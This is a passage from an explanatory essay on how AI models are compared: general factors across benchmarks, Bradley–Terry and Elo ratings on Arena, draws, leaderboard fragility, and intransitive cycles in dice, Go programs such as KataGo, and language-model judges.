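Several analyses from 2026 find an even stronger general factor, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the variation across benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July for 96 configurations (each a model at one effort setting) on 12 benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so the two results are not independent. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used its own tests of 65 models on 163 tasks with 109,564 questions, and found that one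 factor explained almost 70% of the variance.

One objection is that these samples mix old and new models. Shoe size predicts reading ability well among children aged five to fifteen, because both increase with age, but it is nearly useless among ten-year-olds. Similarly, a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, so including both makes the benchmarks' rankings look more alike. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. Rankings of only recent models may differ more from one benchmark to another.

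Zhu tested the objection by removing the part of each score that release date predicts. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share before this adjustment and 59.6% after it. The drop of 14.9 points is uncertain (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7), but it grew to 24.1 points when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. The objection is therefore probably right about part of the general factor, though a large part remains. Release date also carries real information, since newer models really are better. A buyer can rely on that trend when comparing this year's model with one from three years ago, but not when choosing between two models from the same month.

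Size may play a similar role among models whose developers publish it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in these models' scores is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. This statistical model fits the data better than a standard factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappears.

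A strong first factor also doesn't rule out useful information in the others. Zhu predicted each of four benchmarks of paid professional work or tool use from the remaining 11 benchmarks. The average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This small advantage reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Krumdick and colleagues likewise predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately when they estimated several abilities per model instead of one. They predicted a model's scores on 112 other tasks from its answers to 16 well-chosen questions, with an average error below seven percentage points.

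New kinds of test may not follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The combined result correlated strongly (0.86) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but one test, which uses picture puzzles with a missing piece, had a correlation of only 0.09. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, though the contrast is large.

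The most detailed study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 4,000 open models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. The researchers used answers to individual questions to compare six possible structures, from a single general factor to six unrelated ones. They preferred a structure with one general factor plus one for each benchmark. The general factor was strong and rose reliably with model size, but they call the assumption that it is the only factor "untenable". Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the factor specific to instruction following and worse on the one specific to a test of reasoning about stories. Averaging the benchmark scores would partly cancel these two effects and hide both.

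Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by the general factor alone, after correcting for several sources of noise. The new ranking was similar to the old one overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The top places may be unusually unstable on that leaderboard because many entries are variants of the same few models. Still, a score that ranks thousands of models well overall can be unreliable for comparing the best ones.

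### What a strong general factor buys

If scores on different tasks rise and fall together, one system should dominate another more often than if the scores were independent. To estimate how much more often, suppose each score is the sum of a general part, which is the same on every task, and a specific part, which is independent for each task. Both parts are normally distributed, and the general part accounts for a share r of the variance on every task.

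Take two systems, A and B, at random, and let G be A's lead in the general part, scaled to have a variance of 1. On any one task, A is ahead unless B's advantage in the specific part outweighs G. The chance that A is ahead is Φ(G√(r/(1−r))), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Once G is fixed, the tasks are independent, so the chance that A is ahead on all d of them is this number to the power d. Averaging over G, and doubling because B could be the one ahead, gives

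chance that the systems are comparable = 2·E[Φ(G√(r/(1−r)))^d].

For r = 0.5, the square root is 1, which leaves Φ(G), and this is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of its d-th power is therefore 1/(d + 1), and the answer is 2/(d + 1). For other values of r, the answer has to be computed numerically.

| Number of tasks (d) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 80% |
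| 3 | 50% | 69% |
| 5 | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 18% | 46% |
| 15 | 12.5% | 40% |

With ten independent tasks the chance was only 0.2%, so a strong general factor raises it greatly. It also makes Anthropic's table less surprising. If r is 0.8, one of two random systems leads on all 15 lines 40% of the time, compared with once in 16,384 comparisons if the lines were independent. But with r = 0.8 and ten tasks, more than half of all pairs are still incomparable.

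Real values of r are near the upper column. If all 12 benchmarks in Zhu's data were equally correlated, a first component with 79.4% of the variance would imply an r of about 0.78. (Random noise in the scores counts as part of the specific variation, so r would be somewhat higher for true scores.)

Two systems released at the same time are less likely to be comparable. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's general factor. Suppose r is 0.8 overall and half of the general variance disappears when the release date is the same. The general variance then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the specific variance stays at 0.2, and r falls to two thirds. With ten tasks, the chance that the two systems are comparable drops from 46% to 31%.

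The chance is lower still for two systems that are close in overall level. If their general parts are exactly equal, only the specific parts decide which system does better, and each task is an independent coin toss again. The next table shows how the chance grows with the gap between the general parts, measured in standard deviations of the general part, for ten tasks and r = 0.8.

| Gap in general level | Chance that one system dominates the other |
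|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 98% |

The general factor is least useful for comparing the leading models, which is the comparison buyers care about most. A current model is likely to dominate one from 2023, and few people need a statistical model to choose between them. But the leading models of any given month are close together, so they are likely to be incomparable however strong the general factor is across the whole field.

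### Profiles instead of one number

Human test-takers show the limits of a one-dimensional scale more clearly than any difference between companies does. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but near chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, and no single rating can account for both.

An extension of Epoch AI's approach scores four abilities instead of one. They correspond roughly to abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical jobs and older question-answering tests. In August 2026, the extension placed the leading models above every human group in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts, but below individual experts in abstract reasoning. However, only 6% of the underlying table of scores is filled in, so the four abilities depend partly on assumptions, such as that experts are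 at least as good as average people at everything. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs of the fitting procedure placed the human groups differently.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, choose the dimensions in advance instead of extracting them from scores. Their method, ADeLe, appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*. It rates each question's demands on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, fields of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty such as length. Each scale has written descriptions of levels from 0 to "5 or above". A language model used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and human raters checked a sample.

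A system's level on a scale depends on how its success rate falls as the demand rises. These levels form a profile of 18 abilities that, unlike a rating on Epoch AI's index, doesn't change when other systems join the comparison. In the 15 language models Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge depended mostly on size, while quantitative and logical reasoning improved in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A large model that doesn't do this and a small one that does could therefore easily be incomparable.

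Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with four abilities. A system with the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with the demands (0, 4, 1, 0) because its second ability is too low, even though its average ability (2.25) is higher than the average demand (1.25). A second system, with the profile (2, 4, 2, 1), has the same average ability but should succeed. On a question with the demands (0, 0, 4, 0), the first system should succeed and the second should fail.

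Suppose a system solves a question exactly when its abilities meet every demand. Then A's ability profile dominates B's, meaning A is at least as good on every scale, if and only if A can solve every possible question that B can solve. If A falls short on one scale, B can solve a question whose demands equal B's abilities, but A can't. This rule is a simplification, because real systems sometimes fail easy questions and guess hard ones correctly. Zhou and colleagues get better predictions from a program trained on the demand levels. Its predictions were also more accurate than those of standard methods that use the text of the question, especially for new tasks and new benchmarks.

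Ordinary benchmark scores mix the effects of length and difficulty, so ADeLe rates length on a separate scale. Suppose an exercise contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A system that gets each addition right 95% of the time passes only about 60% of such exercises. The score is low because the exercise is long, though it could be mistaken for a sign of weak arithmetic. ADeLe records the exercise as long but arithmetically easy.

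Scales chosen in advance are easier to interpret, but people still have to choose them. The first version covers only text, so two systems with identical profiles could differ widely in how well they read images or use tools.

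## Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

The Epoch Capabilities Index predicts a model's score from the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The same formula can describe a contest between two systems if the rival's strength replaces the benchmark's difficulty. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula for paired comparisons in 1952, and Arena uses it to turn its visitors' votes into ratings.

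### From strengths to win rates

The Bradley–Terry model works like a raffle. Each system holds some number of tickets, p, and when two systems meet, one ticket picked at random from the two piles decides the winner. So

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B),

and the odds are p_A to p_B. A system's strength s is the logarithm of its number of tickets. The log-odds are then the difference s_A − s_B, and the win probability is σ(s_A − s_B), where σ is the logistic curve.

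Odds multiply along a chain, because (p_A/p_B) × (p_B/p_C) = p_A/p_C. If A beats B at odds of two to one and B beats C at three to one, A must beat C at six to one, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. This property is called additivity because multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds.

The physicist Arpad Elo developed the rating scale now standard in chess. On this scale, a player of strength p has a rating of 400 × log₁₀ p plus a constant that is the same for everyone. A player who leads by D points therefore has odds of 10^(D/400) to one of winning.

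| Lead in points | Win rate of the higher-rated system |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 26 | 54% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

According to Arena (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard on 22 November with 1527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and 26 ahead of the model in tenth place. Excluding ties, Carbon should win about 51% of its votes against Argon and 54% against the tenth model. Even with a 200-point gap, the lower-rated model should win about one vote in four. One of Arena's price comparisons shows a gap of this size between Claude Fable 5, at 1506 points, and Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model that scores 1306 and costs less than a four-hundredth as much.

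Even a system with a 400-point lead loses one vote in eleven. Its rating doesn't show whether those losses are random or happen every time someone asks for a poem. A rating lead therefore means winning more often, which is much weaker than dominance. A system that won every vote would have no finite rating, because its odds would be infinite.

### How Arena fits the ratings

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*, whose title is the site's former name. The two models stay anonymous until after the vote, and a filter removes conversations that mention a model or its maker. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting, and can declare a tie or mark both models as bad. Visitors can also pick two models by name to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes don't count.

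By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. These models form 90,951 pairs, so the average pair has only about 100 votes, and pairs that were never on the site at the same time have none. The Bradley–Terry model compares those pairs through shared opponents.

Chess ratings change after every game. If A has 1500 points and B has 1400, A's expected score is 0.64. A win raises A's rating by 0.36 × K and a loss lowers it by 0.64 × K, where K is a fixed step size. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. If A wins 64% of the time, the gains and losses balance.

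Arena once used this method too. But unlike a chess player, a released model normally stays the same, so an early vote is as informative as a late one. Running ratings also keep moving with every new vote. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that these ratings do not converge to the true strengths, while a fit to all the votes at once does, if true strengths exist.

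Arena fits all the votes together and chooses the system strengths that make the recorded results most probable. In the simplest version, each system's expected number of wins at these strengths equals its actual number, with a tie counting as half a win. The published numbers are Bradley–Terry strengths on the Elo scale, though many people still call them Elo ratings.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that new and leading models may appear more often in comparisons, and that a model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the leaderboard. The fit gives more weight to votes on pairs that visitors rarely saw, so that popular pairings don't distort the ratings. Another version of the fit adds terms for the length and formatting of the answers, to separate a preference for long, neatly formatted answers from a preference for the model.

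### Transitivity, one strength and additivity

The Bradley–Terry model combines three assumptions that can fail separately.

- **Transitivity:** "wins more than half of its votes against" is a transitive relation. This rules out cycles but doesn't fix any win rate.
- **One strength per system:** if A is stronger than B, A does at least as well as B against every other opponent. This implies transitivity.
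- **Additivity:** the log-odds of A against B and of B against C add up to the log-odds of A against C. This implies both of the others.

For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, additivity requires A to beat C 69% of the time. A rate of 62% would violate additivity but be compatible with transitivity and with each system having a single strength.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of transitive three-player games in which Elo ratings can rank the players wrongly. In the example below, player 1 narrowly beats both opponents, and player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. The last column gives the best Elo fit when every pair plays equally often.

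| Match | Actual win rate | Rate implied by the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 against player 2 | 55% | 39% |
| Player 1 against player 3 | 55% | 71% |
| Player 2 against player 3 | 95% | 79% |

Player 1 wins most of its games against each opponent, but player 2 is rated 77 points higher because the fitted ratings have to match each player's total number of wins. Over 100 games against each opponent, player 1 wins 110 in total and player 2 wins 140. If player 1's results stay the same, player 2 gets the higher rating whenever it beats player 3 more than 65% of the time. More games wouldn't help, because the error comes from the model and not from chance.

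Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. A more consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. This method ranks the three players correctly. It also predicted hidden results better than Elo ratings did on average over a collection of games, with the largest gains in games known for cycles. When the researchers kept only pairs of online chess players with more than 80 games between them, the fitted numbers described a fully transitive game. StarCraft II, a strategy video game, appeared less transitive than chess.

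### Votes between related models

The three-player example resembles a comparison between two versions of one model and a model from another company. In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu described a similar case with two recordings of the same piece of music. Someone choosing between them notices their few differences, so the better recording wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. Choosing between either recording and a different kind of music is mostly a matter of taste.

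Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether this happens on Arena. They used 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. For each kind of relationship between two models, they added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds of A beating B = k × (s_A − s_B).

The researchers set k to 1 for unrelated models. A value above 1 means that votes between related models are more decisive than the ratings predict. They used public names and documentation to decide which models were related before they looked at any votes.

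| Relationship | 2023–24 votes, ties dropped | 2023–24 votes, ties as half wins | 2025 votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

With a multiplier of 1.37, a 100-point lead over an earlier version means winning about 69% of decisive votes instead of 64%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the 8-billion-parameter version, but their results against the same other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%. These percentages correspond to rating gaps of 105 and 73 points.

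A possible explanation is that a voter's impression of an answer combines the model's strength with a random part, which depends on the request and the voter's taste. Two versions of one model share much of this random part. For example, both may be wordy, and a voter who dislikes wordiness will rate both lower. The shared part cancels out in a direct comparison, so the difference in strength decides more of the votes. If the random parts have correlation ρ, the noise in the comparison shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). If the random parts of unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

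Bakshi and colleagues cannot rule out another explanation, that groups of voters care about different features that related models share. A mixture of languages is unlikely to be the main cause, because the multipliers stay above 1 (1.33, 1.17 and 1.11) when only English votes are counted.

There is good evidence for some effect, but its size is uncertain. The estimate is based on only 17 pairs of versions and 49 pairs of sizes, and it is smaller when ties count as half wins, as they do on Arena. In the 2025 data, which has far fewer votes, the three multipliers together differ significantly from 1, but none is convincing alone. A correction learned from the older votes didn't clearly improve the predicted win rates for newer models.

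Developers who want to know whether a new version beats the old one should therefore compare the two directly. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate with a typical error of three percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many there were. The multiplier makes no difference for Claude Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1, which were both rated 1502 on 22 November.

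### One ranking for different voters and topics

A rating also averages over people and topics. If German speakers prefer A to B four times out of five, and an equal number of Thai speakers prefer B to A just as often, A and B get the same number of votes. Judging by the ratings alone, the choice wouldn't seem to matter, although each group has a clear favourite.

The gap between two models can vary widely by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an older open model, on 30 requests from each of several topics, with another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to Elo leads of 585 and 23 points. Thirty requests per topic give only rough estimates, but the two results are too far apart for a single Elo gap to fit both.

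Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that language divides voters in a similar way. They analysed about 89,000 decisive votes from Arena on 52 models in 116 languages, and fitted separate rankings for languages, language families, topics and combinations of these. Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa.

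Several of the paper's other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. According to the abstract, nearly two thirds of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each is offset by an opposite vote on the same two models. The introduction puts the share at 72.28%. Neither figure shows that groups disagree. If every group gives the better model in each pair 64% of its votes, the other 36% offset an equal number of those, so 72% of all votes cancel even though the groups agree.

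The paper also describes the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, because its conversion table equates a 50-point lead with a win rate of only 53%. The correct figure is 57%. The table uses powers of e instead of the powers of 10 in the paper's own definition of the Elo scale. About 400 votes would usually be enough to distinguish a 57% win rate from an even contest.

The rankings by language fit the votes in their language much better than the overall ranking does, but Moondra and colleagues tested them on the same votes they had used to fit them. Some groups had as few as 50 votes. With 52 models, each model then appears fewer than two times on average, so a ranking can match the votes closely without predicting new ones.

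In their most striking result, five rankings together cover 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A set of rankings covers a vote if at least one of them gave the winner a 65% chance or more. This standard is easy to meet because any of the five can count for any vote. Even two rankings would cover every vote if one were the reverse of the other and neighbouring models were at least 108 points apart.

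Speakers of different languages may still prefer different models. In early 2024, 77% of Arena's conversations were in English, so the overall ranking may be a poor guide for speakers of other languages. To establish that preferences differ by language, someone would have to fit a ranking to half of a language's votes and show that it predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does.

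### What a draw means

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena data sets in which 30% to 40% of the votes are draws. A rating system treats a draw as evidence that the two models are equally strong. A model with 1500 points that draws with one at 1400 scores 0.5 instead of the expected 0.64 and loses points. But they may have drawn because the request was so easy that any model would have answered it well.

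Tang and colleagues replayed three sets of votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They tried four rating systems, each with and without updates for draws. Skipping the updates for draws improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the system, even though the results to be predicted still included draws. For Bradley–Terry ratings on votes about search, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come simply from using fewer votes.

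GPT-4.1 then rated 3,000 of the requests for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where both models tend to arrive at the same answer. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on the likelihood of a draw.

The gains in accuracy are small, and they come from ratings updated as votes came in, rather than fitted to all votes together as Arena's are. But Bakshi and colleagues found that draws depend on more than how close two models are in strength. Two versions of one model drew in 44% of their votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models, and closeness in rating explained only part of the difference. Voters seem to find related models either indistinguishable or clearly different. Most of the improvement from the researchers' correction came from treating draws separately rather than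 from changing the odds of winning.

### How secure first place is

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Testing every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to check. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another into first place. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

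A loss to a much lower-rated model affects a model's rating more than other losses do, because a vote's effect grows with the difference between the expected and actual result. But if a model has 5,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, removing one loss to a model rated 200 points lower raises its rating by only about a tenth of a point. Two votes can therefore change which model leads only if the top two have almost identical ratings.

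Rankings outside AI can also change when a few results are removed. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a similar ranking. The MT-Bench ranking, based on experts' judgments of answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues credit the experts and the questions, but MT-Bench also had only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

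The result is a good reason not to assume that the model in first place is better than the others. Beside each model's rank, Arena now shows the best and worst ranks compatible with the margins of error. Suppose three models have ranges of 1520–1534, 1513–1527 and 1495–1505. The first two ranges overlap, so either model could be first or second, while the third model is third in any case. Showing these ranks doesn't fully solve the problem, since Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where dropping a few votes turned a sole leader into one of several leaders.

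### The case for the ratings

The failures of additivity barely affect the overall order. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the ratings for relationships between models, the new order had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the old one. The average model moved by 2.2 points, and none moved by more than eight. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, and for these the direct results matched those inferred from shared opponents almost perfectly on average. A buyer who wants a rough order of hundreds of chat models can therefore use the ratings with some confidence, even though the win rates they imply for related models are too close to 50%.

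Defenders of Arena also point out that its voters mostly agree with experts. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to fact-check answers from GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, without telling them which model wrote which. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters missing factual errors.

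However, the voters and the students picked GPT-4 Turbo as the winner in 76% to 89% of these comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two people who each favoured it that often would agree by chance roughly 67% to 75% of the time. The check is therefore good evidence that voters and experts prefer the same model when one is much stronger, but it doesn't test whether they would agree about two leading models a few points apart.

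Chiang and colleagues also expect most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and they note that the votes measure the helpfulness of answers, not their safety.

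## When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Head-to-head results can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Three dice with unusual numbers can produce one when the higher roll wins. Die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. All three dice average 5.

| Match | Rolls that win for the first die | Chance |
|---|---|---|
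| A against B | 2–1, 4–1, 9–1, 9–6, 9–8 | 5/9 |
| B against C | 6–3, 6–5, 8–3, 8–5, 8–7 | 5/9 |
| C against A | 3–2, 5–2, 5–4, 7–2, 7–4 | 5/9 |

When three dice beat each other in a cycle, no order of strength fits the results. A player who lets the opponent choose a die first can always pick one that beats it. If every pair plays equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three dice the same rating and predicts that every match is even.

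### Dominance rules out cycles of three

Suppose die X stochastically dominates die Y, meaning that X is at least as likely as Y to reach any given threshold. Then X does at least as well as Y against any other die, because whatever that die rolls, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed it and no more likely than Y to fall short. The other die can be a second copy of Y. Two copies of Y beat each other equally often, so X beats Y at least as often as it loses to Y.

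So no die in a cycle of three dominates another. B can't dominate A, because B loses to A more often than it wins. A can't dominate B either. If it did, A would do at least as well against C as B does, and so would beat C, but C beats A. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so all three pairs are incomparable. You can also see this by sorting each die's numbers. A has (9, 4, 2), B has (8, 6, 1) and C has (7, 5, 3), so each die has the largest number in one position.

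The proof assumes that the two dice roll independently. AI systems often attempt the same tasks, and in that case stochastic dominance isn't enough to rule out a cycle. In an earlier example, A stochastically dominated B but scored lower on two of the three tasks. Task-by-task dominance does rule out cycles of three, because a system that dominates B in this way also beats any third system on every task where B does.

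Incomparable systems don't have to form a cycle. In the first section's three-system example, C was incomparable with both A and B, but the task contests still gave the order A, B, C.

### Weak and strong transitivity

A *Condorcet winner* is a system that beats every other one in pairwise comparison. The three dice have no Condorcet winner. A fourth die with a 10 on every face would be one, although the other three would still form a cycle. Someone who only wants the best system can therefore ignore any cycles among the systems it beats.

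Head-to-head results can be orderly to different degrees. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The usual conditions place these requirements on A's win rate against C:

| Condition | A's win rate against C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | more than 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60%, the lower of the two rates |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70%, the higher of the two rates |
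| Additivity | exactly 78% |

Weak stochastic transitivity only rules out cycles. Strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever each system has a single strength, as defined in the previous section, so that a stronger system does at least as well against every opponent as a weaker one does. Each condition in the table implies the ones above it.

### Splitting results into two parts

Any table of head-to-head results is the sum of a transitive part, which ratings can describe, and a cyclic part, which they can't. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) describes this split for log-odds, which are equivalent to leads in Elo points. In an invented example, A leads B by 60 points, B leads C by 60, and A leads C by 30.

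| Match | Lead | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +60 | +30 | +30 |
| B against C | +60 | +30 | +30 |
| C against A | −30 | −60 | +30 |

Each system's rating is the sum of its leads divided by the number of systems, which gives A 30, B 0 and C −30. The transitive part of each lead is the difference between the two systems' ratings, and the rest is the cyclic part.

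These results have a cyclic part but no cycle, since A beats both others. With the same ratings, a cycle would appear only if the cyclic part were larger than 60 points. For the dice, the transitive part is zero and the cyclic part is 39 points.

The cyclic part takes far more numbers to describe when there are many systems. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and ratings can account for 19 independent numbers, which leaves 171 for the cyclic part. Estimating all of them from votes takes a great deal of data.

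### Elo ratings depend on who plays whom

Hamilton and colleagues also studied what happens to Elo ratings when log-odds don't add. They proved that any fixed schedule connecting all the players has exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. The ratings therefore settle around definite values, even if the results form a cycle. But whenever log-odds don't add, some other schedule leads to different values.

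The ranking of the three dice depends on which match is missing. If A plays B and B plays C, but C never plays A, A ends up 39 points above B, and B 39 points above C. That puts A first, 78 points above C, even though C beats A. If the missing match is A against B, B comes first, and if it is B against C, C does. Each die can come first or last, and more rolls won't change this.

The schedule can reverse the ranking of two systems even when there is no cycle. In the table above, B leads C by 60 points when they meet. If both play only A, B finishes 60 points below A and C finishes 30 below, so C is rated higher than B.

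The problem can get worse if the schedule depends on the ratings, as when a website matches players of similar strength. The ratings then change the schedule, which changes the ratings again. Hamilton and colleagues use their result to explain why such ratings may never settle. Arena gives extra weight to rarely compared pairs, which should reduce the effect of the schedule.

### Cycles in games

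Players of real games do form cycles. In 2019, Balduzzi and colleagues split game results into transitive and cyclic parts to study how game-playing programs interact. In 2020, Czarnecki and colleagues found that real games resemble a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling. The top is widest in the middle because cycles are most common among players of middling skill and rarer among very weak or very strong ones. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) summarises both results.

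Despite this pattern, cycles can matter even for the strongest programs, as in the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched about 2,400 times more per move than at that setting.

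The adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a beginner's level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human novice, and a novice can beat the adversary.

The adversary chose its moves as if its human opponents played like KataGo, which weakens this check. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped the adversary much, because it also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

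KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such games to its training. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same version with more search. KataGo still won more than half of those games, so the result shows a serious weakness but not a cycle.

Later adversaries again won a majority of games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that one won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version and another won 56% against its May 2024 version, even though KataGo used 16 times as much search in the second test. More search does help KataGo. According to *Beyond the Board*, searching 16 times as much reduced the adversary's win rate against the December version from 65% to 27%. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, adds that a Go program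 built on a different kind of neural network had the same weakness.

People can exploit it too. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the approach from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo player online. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, extra stones that the weaker player places before the game starts. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) reported that the champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that people could now beat the best programs this way, also after giving them nine stones. He described it as finding a bug, not as winning by strength.

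Ordinary good play is much less effective against KataGo than exploiting its weakness. People who know the weakness can beat KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, according to 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, but he started with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to technews (2026) in *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか*.

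KataGo is therefore better than any human at ordinary play, but it does not beat every opponent. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Cycles between strong and weak programs may seem rare only because few people have looked for them.

### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

Many evaluations use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. AlpacaEval, one such benchmark, compares every model's answers with those of a single baseline model. Xu and colleagues checked whether the judge's preferences form cycles. They chose four groups of three models and had the judge compare all three pairs of answers to each instruction. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so they had the judge compare each pair twice in each order.

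With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions produced a cycle, depending on the group of models. The rate was highest for three models of similar quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% in every group, including one that ranged from GPT-4o to a small Mistral model.

If a judge decides each of the three pairs by tossing a coin, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, a rate of 25%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to that, so its cycles are better evidence that it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones than that it had stable but circular preferences. Xu and colleagues also suspect that it mostly followed its biases.

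Averaging over instructions removed the cycles. When GPT-4-Turbo compared 20 models, seeing each pair of answers in both orders, none of the 1,140 possible groups of three models formed a cycle. A few cycles appeared when the researchers used a single judgment per pair, with the answers in random order, so at least some cycles between models come from careless measurement. A judge's verdicts can therefore be unreliable for ranking three particular answers but adequate for deciding which of two models gives better answers overall.

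### Cycles in human votes

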